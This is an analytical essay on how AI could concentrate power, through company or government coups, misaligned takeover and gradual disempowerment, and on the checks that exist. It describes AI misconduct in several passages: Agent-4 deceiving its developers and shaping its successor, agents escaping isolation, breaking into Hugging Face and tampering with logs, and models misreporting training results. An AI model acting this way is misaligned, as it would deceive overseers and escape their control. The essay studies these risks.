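In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a shorter argument that relies much more on an intelligence explosion. Cotra first claims that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws because AI can discover so many of them. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and every army may eventually need it to defend against other armies' AI.

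This dependence is manageable while several companies sell similar systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, so a government that distrusts one of them can buy from another. But Cotra thinks there is a good chance that in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months would make one company's AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems, and that no other AI or human institution could defend against it. People might then have to rely on the leading company's AI, such as Claude if Anthropic were ahead, to protect them from that same AI.

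The company could then sell its AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would come to depend on it. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to the company's chief executive, AI agents loyal to someone outside the government would in effect run it. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

The size of the gap is the weakest part of the argument. The elevenfold advantage in software efficiency calculated earlier for a three-month lead could be enough to win a contest between automated hackers, but it might not leave a government defenceless, because a government can also disconnect its networks, cut off a data centre's electricity or arrest the company's executives. Cotra's conclusion therefore holds only if the intelligence explosion is steep, the lead is longer, or the government waits too long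 to act.

A government that depends on the company seems more likely than a private arsenal. Weapons take time to build and test, and a company that kept its AI off the market would lose the income to pay for them. A government could become dependent through a series of sensible purchases. By the time it had reason to stop buying, it might no longer be able to run its armed forces without the company.

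Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra, thinks it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The executive branch could then control the release of new models and what developers train them to value. That would protect the government from the company but give a president or prime minister control of the most powerful AI.

### Where the 23 percent comes from

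In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, a blogger who uses the name nonplus estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest risks are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. The first does not require a coup, because an autocrat already faces few checks at home. The partnership is plausible because the company would supply the AI, and the head of government would supply legal authority and an army.

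Routes involving company leaders add up to a chance of only about 8 percent, though that is still about a third of the total. The figure is low because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. This reason suggests that the 8 percent covers attempts made without a head of government's help.

As nonplus explains, all these figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around them are wide. Breaking a question into parts can expose a bad assumption, but it can't supply evidence about events that have never happened. Small changes in the inputs can also have large effects. If a route had four steps and each had a 70 percent chance, the whole route would have a 24 percent chance. At 60 percent for each step, it would have a 13 percent chance, and few people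 could say with confidence whether 60 or 70 percent was right for the steps of a future coup.

The 23 percent applies only if both of its conditions hold. Someone who thought there was a 60 percent chance of that would put the risk from such futures at about 14 percent, then add the risk from futures where either condition fails. A coup in one country counts toward the figure only if it leads to control of humanity's future, and rule by a group of 30 does not count. The chance that somebody uses AI to seize a single country could be considerably higher.

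The model's comparison between routes may be more useful than its total. Even if all its numbers are wrong, heads of government start with authority, soldiers and access to secrets, while company leaders have to acquire all three.

### Losing the checks without a coup

Checks on power can stop working without anyone overthrowing a government. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's overview for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, describes two slower processes as well as deliberate seizures of power. A company or country could become rich enough to influence or bypass existing institutions. Most people could also lose the ability to understand what was happening, because developers worked in secret, events moved too fast, or people relied on advice from AI systems that favoured the companies that built them. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which of these matters most.

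In a fictional example, the American government merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Later the president proposes to block Apex's merger with its main rival, but the proposal is dropped after the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake America. Apex's AI is subtly serving the company, and nobody outside has an AI model good enough to detect it. By 2035 the executives have no need to seize control of the council, though they could.

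The example is plausible because nobody has to obviously break the law or convince soldiers to do anything. But the council does have to accept advice from only one supplier, which has money at stake in the answer. A competent government would get a second opinion, unless every other adviser was much worse.

Growing rich enough to ignore governments would take longer. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. A company that started at 1 percent and doubled its output every year would need nearly seven years to match the rest of the world, if everyone else's output stayed flat. Governments could tax it, regulate it or break it up during that time. The danger would be greater if the company became the main source of tax revenue, because politicians would then have a reason to protect it.

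### Who could stop it?

Governments have the strongest means of stopping a company. AI needs data centres, which are in known places and use a lot of electricity, and police can enter them. But a government has to act before the company has robots, weapons or control of essential services, and the best evidence of danger may be inside the company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that a company's own governance is unlikely to be enough, because it was not designed or tested to restrain political power. A chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it.

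Protection against one danger can increase another. *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers that a government lead the first project to build AI with general human-level abilities. But the coup report warns that a single national project would make coups more likely, and nonplus attributes most of the risk to heads of government. According to 80,000 Hours, more government oversight of AI companies could stop an executive from seizing power but help an official do so.

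Employees could refuse to take part, warn the public or go to a competitor. They have this power because AI research still depends on people, but automation would gradually take it away. A company might replace its researchers simply because AI is cheaper and faster, but anyone who later wanted to misuse its systems would then have fewer people to deceive. Rival developers could keep checking one another's models for longer, provided none got too far ahead.

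Superior intelligence also might not help much in politics if power comes mainly from authority and trust, as the essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site argues. Forethought admits that it isn't clear how much better than people AI will be at campaigning or strategy. But persuasion would matter much less if the army were automated, because nobody would have to persuade the soldiers.

AI could also strengthen the checks. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes how citizens could use AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Page's darker scenario resembles George Orwell's *1984*, where people working for the state watch citizens through their television screens. No real state has had enough staff to watch everyone, but AI could do the watching. Both scenarios could happen in the same country. Better-informed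 citizens would be most useful while elections and courts still worked, and they might notice an attempt to weaken either. They could do much less once a ruler no longer needed their votes or labour.

Talking about these dangers is also risky. A president could cite the threat of a corporate coup to take over the AI companies, and a company could cite the threat of a dictatorship to keep its best systems from the government. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone expects someone else to seize power, some may try to do so first. It recommends less confrontational language and measures that are hard to misuse, such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties.

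Forethought also hopes for agreement between powerful people, because none of them yet knows who would be in a position to seize power, and most would lose if somebody else did. This reason to cooperate will weaken if one developer or government pulls clearly ahead. Forethought also expects many leaders to be opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but would not spend years removing safeguards first. If so, even safeguards that a determined leader could defeat would prevent some attempts.

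Would-be rulers also have to trust their AI. They may not want to put it in charge of an army if they suspect it has aims of its own. Better methods of making AI do what its controllers intend would remove this deterrent, which is why nonplus's estimate assumes that such methods work. If they only seem to work, the AI may still have hidden aims. Forethought thinks such an AI could help a leader into power and later take it for itself.

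## How could AI systems themselves come to hold power?

AI systems could come to hold power in two ways. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could take power against people's wishes. Or people could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lost influence over economies and governments, even if no system tried to take power. An intelligence explosion would make a takeover harder to prevent, but the slower loss of influence could happen without an explosion.

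### Why a developer may not know what it has built

Developers train an AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its aims into its code. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues point out that a company can observe whether a model seems to follow its rules but can't check whether training has given it the intended aims. A model that is honest in every test may value honesty, or it may have learned to be honest only where a test could detect a lie. The difference would matter only on questions whose answers people couldn't check.

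An AI with a mistaken goal could seek power even if the goal had nothing to do with power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI would be more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it gained resources and avoided being switched off. An AI whose only goal was to raise a company's profits would have a reason to hide its plans from managers who might stop it.

### What an intelligence explosion would add

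An intelligence explosion would leave fewer people who understand the research. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Developers could use AI to oversee AI, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and recent generations of models have been harder to oversee than earlier ones. Owen and Bye caught two models reporting only the luckiest of several training runs, which a manager who hadn't run an experiment for years might have missed.

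A misaligned system could also shape its successors. As long as people design each new model, they have a chance to avoid repeating the last one's flaws. But if the flawed model chose the training examples, wrote the tests and reported the results, it could pass on its aims. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility of a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupting every later one. This would work much like a secret loyalty, except that no executive would have ordered it.

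Larger jumps between models would leave less time to learn from failures. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months. At today's pace, three years of progress would come in twelve steps, and people could study what went wrong at each. At ten times the pace, the same progress would take less than four months and come in one or two steps. Society might then face a very dangerous system without first seeing mildly dangerous ones as a warning.

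*AI 2027* combines these three problems in a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Each generation of its AI is harder to supervise, and the staff matter less and less. A system called Agent-4 pretends to be obedient while it prepares to design its successor. In one of the two endings, it builds Agent-5 with one goal, to "make the world safe for Agent-4". In the other, OpenBrain discovers the deception and shuts Agent-4 down. Its authors call the scenario "one of many possible futures", and it isn't evidence that any of these things will happen.

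*AI 2027 Response*, an online critique, objects that Agent-4 would also have trouble trusting Agent-5. If people can't be sure what training has produced, an AI system might not be sure either. A misaligned AI that understood this might delay building a successor, or change itself only in small steps. But it might also understand its own workings much better than its developers did, in which case the problem would hold it back less.

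### Do unwanted traits pass from model to model?

Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether a model passes on its traits by accident when another model trains on its output. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or broadly misaligned behaviour. The teacher then wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers had removed every reference to it. Nature Asia reports that the effect appeared when the teacher and student were versions of the same model, and that most of the traits were very simple.

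Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the chain to ten generations. They trained a small model to prefer owls, had it write 30,000 number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that contained only numbers. That copy wrote the sequences for the next one, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never named the owl in 300 answers. The model trained to prefer owls named it every time, the next generation 56 percent of the time, and the tenth 21 percent.

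The trait could also be present without affecting what the model wrote. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's toward that of the owl-loving models. When they removed the standard instruction that had preceded every prompt in training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted on every question. A safety test based only on the answers would have missed this. The researchers could measure the shift only because they knew which trait to look for and had models that displayed it, and an inspector searching for an unknown aim would have neither advantage.

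In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found more reassuring results when they followed seven traits, including misalignment and contempt for humanity, through chains of models that each trained on the previous one's writing. The traits mostly faded or stayed level. In one set of 270 trials, a trait grew stronger in only 12. Models whose traits grew usually wrote worse, and one produced almost nothing but emojis. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's. When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

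Restarting therefore looks like a useful defence against a trait that grows by accident. It doesn't necessarily remove the trait, since Vo and colleagues restarted at every generation and the preference for owls persisted. Inspecting the training text may not help much. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained student models on accurate paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by as much as 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the text contradicted the preference. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment passed from teacher to student even when the student trained on its own answers under the teacher's guidance.

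A trait can even spread between different companies' models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1.

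A lingering preference for owls is very different from a hidden plan to take power. The experiments suggest that accidental misalignment would more often persist or fade than grow out of control. They are less reassuring about deliberate corruption, because the researchers introduced each trait only once, at the start, whereas a system in charge of training could reinforce its aims in every generation.

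### Could people or rival systems prevent a takeover?

Developers already correct many faults by retraining a model, and automated researchers might help them do this better. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests that mild misalignment may not last. If AI systems are aligned enough to do useful work on alignment, each generation could help to align the next one better. If they are too misaligned for that, they might sabotage the work while pretending to help. Anthropic similarly says that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as they build their successors, or that sufficiently aligned models could find solutions that people have missed. The company says this is among the things it is least certain about.

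The outcome therefore depends on how well aligned the first automated researchers are, and on whether people can tell. There is some evidence that AI can speed up safety research. Claude agents beat two human researchers on a safety problem, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. But that problem came with a reliable score, and nobody has one for whether an AI system's hidden aims are good. Fixing problems can also take longer than finding them. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and people struggled to repair them fast enough.

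Ord expects automated research to speed up work on AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or a company's deliberations. A developer could offset this by assigning most of its automated researchers to safety, but a developer only three months ahead of a rival might not want to give up its lead.

Several AI systems might also keep one another in check. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenBrain has two rivals, each one month behind. By the earlier calculation, the leader's software would be only about three times as efficient as theirs even after a tenfold speed-up. Systems that close could plausibly detect each other's attacks and warn people about them. They would be a weaker check if similar training had given them similar faults, or if they gained more from a deal with one another than from protecting people. Good's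 two machines at a summit decide to connect themselves into one, which would leave no separate system to warn people.

The weakest part of the takeover argument is the assumption that AI will seek power. Bostrom's reasoning applies to systems with long-term goals that they pursue across many situations, but developers might train systems that finish a task and stop. In *AI 2027*, a fictional safety team finds that one model could escape and copy itself, but not that it would want to. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026, AI agents under test acted outside their assigned limits and reached real systems. These incidents are good evidence that limits on AI can fail, but they do little to show that AI systems want to rule.

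Power-seeking could be a serious danger even if it were rare. If one misaligned system could shape all its successors, a single case at the wrong time might be enough. But nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is, and developers with many intermediate models to study would have a good chance of catching the problem first.

### Power that nobody seizes

Kulveit and colleagues call the slower route gradual disempowerment. The idea rests on their view that economies and states serve people because they depend on people's work. Voting and boycotts also give people influence, but the influence that comes from being needed is easier to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

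A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because somebody needed the customer's work and paid for it. For over a century, about 60 percent of American economic output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people need. In a mild version of this outcome, people might still live well on government payments or investments while AI-run companies traded mostly with one another. In a severe version, those companies would outbid people for land and energy.

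Wages might not give much warning before AI replaces human workers. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it automates the last ones. People may also stop training for a profession because they expect AI to take it over, which would make that takeover more likely.

States could change in a similar way. Even autocrats have needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after about two generations. A state run by AI would no longer need educated workers. It might provide safer streets and better services, but its laws might become so complicated that nobody could challenge them without an AI lawyer.

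The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how much it harmed people.

AI systems could come to hold power without disobeying anyone, because competition may push people to hand decisions over to them. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one whose managers check everything, and a government may fear falling behind a less cautious rival. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion. AI only has to become a better or cheaper substitute for people in most roles, whether that takes five years or fifty. Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but the argument would still matter even if he is right.

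Rapid AI progress would make it harder for society to respond, because elections and lawmaking would not speed up too. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could test propaganda and addictive entertainment faster than people learned to resist them. Davidson's strongest reason for optimism is that people would see a gradual problem developing and could deal with it as they came to understand it, probably with AI's help. An intelligence explosion would leave them much less time to do so.

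### Would people really lose everything?

Davidson doubts that well-aligned AI would leave all people powerless. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and data centres, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He also can't see how competition would disempower the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies, since they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen and agree to stop it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

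This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it wouldn't reassure most people, who own little capital and run neither a government nor an AI company. Ownership may not protect the rich either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. The British monarch still approves every law but no longer decides what the laws say. However, people could see that change happening, since it took a civil war, the execution of one king and the overthrow of another.

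Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might govern better. Even if it did, people would depend on its staying well aligned, and they might have no way to take the power back if it didn't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political organisation and conflict. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI alone to provoke upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. American towns have already blocked data centres. But AI could make strikes futile, and an AI-run police force might stop a protest before it began. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, but the danger is also easier to dismiss then.

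So far, the evidence for gradual disempowerment comes mostly from history. Most of the economy has not yet adopted AI deeply, and AI companies, which have adopted it much more, still need their staff.

### The developer and the machine

A developer and a misaligned machine would become powerful by similar means. Both would need AI to do work that people can now refuse to do, and both would benefit from a large lead over competitors and a laboratory with few human researchers. Inspecting an AI system for a secret loyalty is also much like inspecting it for a hidden aim that arose by accident, because in both cases the inspector has to find out what the system would do when nobody could stop it.

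A human dictator and an AI system would differ most once in power. A dictator grows old and wants at least some other people alive, while a machine might have no such need. The worst outcome of a machine taking power is therefore worse, possibly including human extinction. But a company or head of government already has money, legal authority and people who will follow instructions. A machine would have to acquire these or work through someone who had them. For an early AI system, helping an ambitious leader might be the easiest way to gain power.

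Some remedies for one danger make the other worse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers over AI research could slow down every company except a favoured one. Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxing AI to support everyone would leave people with an income but make them dependent on the state. The table compares these measures with three others.

| Measure | Risk that AI systems hold power | Risk that a few people hold power |
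|---|---|---|
| Train AI to obey its developer in everything | Lower, if the training works | Higher, because the AI would refuse nothing |
| Put the most advanced AI in one secure project | Lower, because there is less pressure to race | Higher, because no rival can check the project |
| Let a government halt AI research | Lower, if it acts in time | Higher, if it spares a favoured company |
| Tax AI and pay everyone an income | Lower, because people can still influence what companies make | Higher, because people depend on the state |
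| Let independent inspectors examine models and their training | Lower | Lower |

The hardest question is how obedient an AI should be. An AI that does whatever its developer says will help with a coup if told to, while one that follows its own judgement may resist correction when its judgement is bad. A developer could try to avoid both problems by training AI to refuse seriously harmful orders but never to resist being corrected or switched off. The system could then refuse to help with a coup without gaining any power of its own.

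But a developer who can correct an AI can also train it to stop refusing, and if obedient AI did the retraining, no researchers would be there to object.

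## What could keep such power in check, and what exists today?

Outside inspectors, governments, company boards, rival states and citizens with good AI of their own could all help keep such power in check. But in December 2026 most of the checks on AI developers were voluntary or slow. The strongest check controlled when the public could use a new model but did little to limit how the developer used it internally.

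A useful check must act in time and restrain the right party. A regulator that takes three months to respond may be far too late if a developer is working at ten times today's pace. A president who can stop any company from releasing a model may restrain the companies well, but the president's own power would then need a check too.

### Looking inside the companies

The first signs of an intelligence explosion would probably appear inside a company, where serious failures can also start. In 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its own agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on hacking tests. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and reached the internet without permission. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. According to Duball, in *White House, major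 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI had not heeded staff worries about security months earlier.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making developers report a standard set of figures to officials and independent auditors. The split of research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research would help show whether an intelligence explosion is possible. AI's share of research contributions and the growth of algorithmic efficiency would help show whether one had begun. Developers would also have to explain how they decide to use AI more widely in research, where AI influences high-stakes decisions, and how they supervise it.

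A written report depends on the honesty of the company that writes it, so Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test systems before a developer uses them internally, or that auditors be stationed inside some companies. They compare this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at American nuclear plants, and with the office that supervises national banks. An inspector who works in the building can notice a change within days, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. In that time, a developer working at ten times today's pace would make the progress that now takes about two years.

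Existing law provides only a partial check. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI law, but that law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that a developer keeps to itself.

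Chan and colleagues conclude that such rules either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. A developer could comply with SB 53 without telling California how fast its automated researchers were improving their successors.

The newest American commitments are also voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and create a board committee to evaluate the findings. The companies were already doing some of this or had already promised it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but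 Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The companies have agreed that each will form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. They would be much less useful against an executive who wanted a secretly loyal model, because the executive's own company hires the auditor.

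The table translates these delays into progress at today's pace, for a developer working ten times as fast.

| Rule or commitment | Time it allows | Progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act: report an incident | 72 hours | 1 month |
| SB 53: report a critical incident | 15 days | 5 months |
| SB 53: summarise risks from internal use | About 3 months | 2.5 years |
| White House accord: hire an auditor after signing | About 3 months | 2.5 years |

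Deciding on the response beforehand would help more than speeding up paperwork. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. For example, a law could require inspectors to move into a company as soon as AI leads half of its research. Legislators could then spend two years on the law before an intelligence explosion instead of during one. But someone would have to measure how much of the research AI leads, and at present the only such measurements come from the companies.

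### Licensing in all but name

The US government showed in 2026 that it could act within days. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July.

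Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national could use the models. Export controls had mostly covered chips until then, and a Lawfare analysis describes the order as their first use to control access to an AI model. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release about twelve days later.

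*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licence requirement. The centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that one president controls the releases, without authority from Congress and under rules the public can't read. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists basic facts that remain unknown, such as which models the framework covers.

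A limit on releases also applies at the wrong point to slow an intelligence explosion, because the developer can still use the model in its own research. While the public waits, the developer's automated researchers can keep working, and the gap between the developer and everyone else grows. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, warns that under the order, the government and a developer could keep a model among "trusted partners" indefinitely. That may be justified for a model that can break into power grids, but it would also create the exclusive access that Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes as dangerous.

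The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but if the rules and decisions stayed secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether something like this had happened.

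A court has restrained the government in one related dispute. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the company in court, says the department was retaliating because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. The court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction. Just Security reports that some people attributed the June export controls to the same dispute, because it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

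The injunction is good evidence that a judge can protect a company from the executive before a full trial. But Anthropic had to sue to get it, and no case reaches a judge if a company quietly agrees to the government's requests.

### Boards, founders and lawsuits

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, faster than any regulator could act, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because OpenAI could not run without its staff. If AI systems did the research, the staff would have much less influence, and the outcome of such a dispute might depend on which side the AI obeyed.

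Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. When this structure took effect, the two boards had nearly the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

Anthropic's structure gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but doing so would not reduce this control. It ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of the founders in it for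 90 days.

This should protect Anthropic from investors who want faster growth at the expense of safety, but it restrains the founders less. The trust's directors could still dismiss a founder who was chief executive, provided that they knew what was happening and that people and AI systems inside the company followed their instructions. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so it matters a great deal who must agree to amendments.

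People outside an AI developer can sue it. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks AI's harms will fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but it would do little to deter someone who expected to control the courts before they ruled.

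### Slowing down

Some developers have begun to slow their own work. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

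Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is probably so low in large part because research continues during the delay. Anthropic is still running its smaller experiments, and its competitors have not adopted a similar delay.

A pause by one company affects who leads more than when the technology arrives. Suppose Anthropic were three months ahead and the pause delayed it by the full six weeks. In the 17-month example, its advantage in software efficiency at the tenfold point would fall from elevenfold to a little over fourfold. That would help if the fear were that Anthropic would become dominant, but not if the developer that caught up were less careful.

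Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This could matter more during an explosion, because a fixed wait slows development most when progress is fastest. If new models arrive every three months, a two-week wait lengthens each development cycle by about 15 percent. If automated research had shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. However, agents could go on improving their tools between models.

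Chan and colleagues suggest considering a limit on how fast all developers may advance AI capabilities. If every developer kept to today's pace, a three-month lead would stay a modest advantage. But it is difficult to measure capabilities well enough to enforce the limit, and a company that evaded it would become the leader.

Governments would therefore need ways to check compliance. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, and procedures, agreed in advance with their operators, for pausing particular jobs. Pausing a job would be quicker than a lawsuit and less drastic than cutting off the electricity. Whoever can order a pause could also stop a political opponent's work, so it matters who has that power.

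Competition law is an obstacle for companies that want to agree among themselves to slow down. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

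The subscribers have some reason to worry, because a few companies that can agree to develop AI more slowly can also agree to charge more for it or keep newcomers out. A public rule that applies to everyone avoids much of this problem, but legislators have to pass it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that agreement in Congress remained elusive.

### Threats between states

One country's rules do not bind another, but states could restrain one another by threatening sabotage, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. The paper argues that no state would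 try, because each would expect this response. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Unlike most other checks, this one doesn't need the leader's consent, and a rival state can use it even against a government that its own courts can no longer restrain. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while this check would require a state to act before the harm, on evidence about what somebody else's software might soon be able to do.

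That evidence would be hard to get in a software-driven explosion. New factories and power stations show up in satellite images, but a data centre looks the same whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. A rival might act too late if it waited for proof, but acting on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary training run. It is also unclear how much a strike would achieve if the target had copies of its algorithms and model weights elsewhere, though destroyed chips would take much longer to replace.

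Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing the risk of escalation by stating in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centres away from cities. Chan and colleagues similarly want states to clarify whether and how they would deter one another, and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. Clearer threats would reduce misunderstandings, but states would still need inspections or technical means of verification to know what was running on another country's chips.

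The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump, reluctant to cooperate further because America was ahead, asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" The country in the lead has less to gain from an agreement to slow down, and by the time the other country has more to offer, it may be too late.

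Deterrence restrains states but not the people inside them. Fear of foreign sabotage could give a president a reason to bring AI research into one secret, well-guarded project. Foreign rivals might then be the only people still able to stop the project.

### Better defences and shared access

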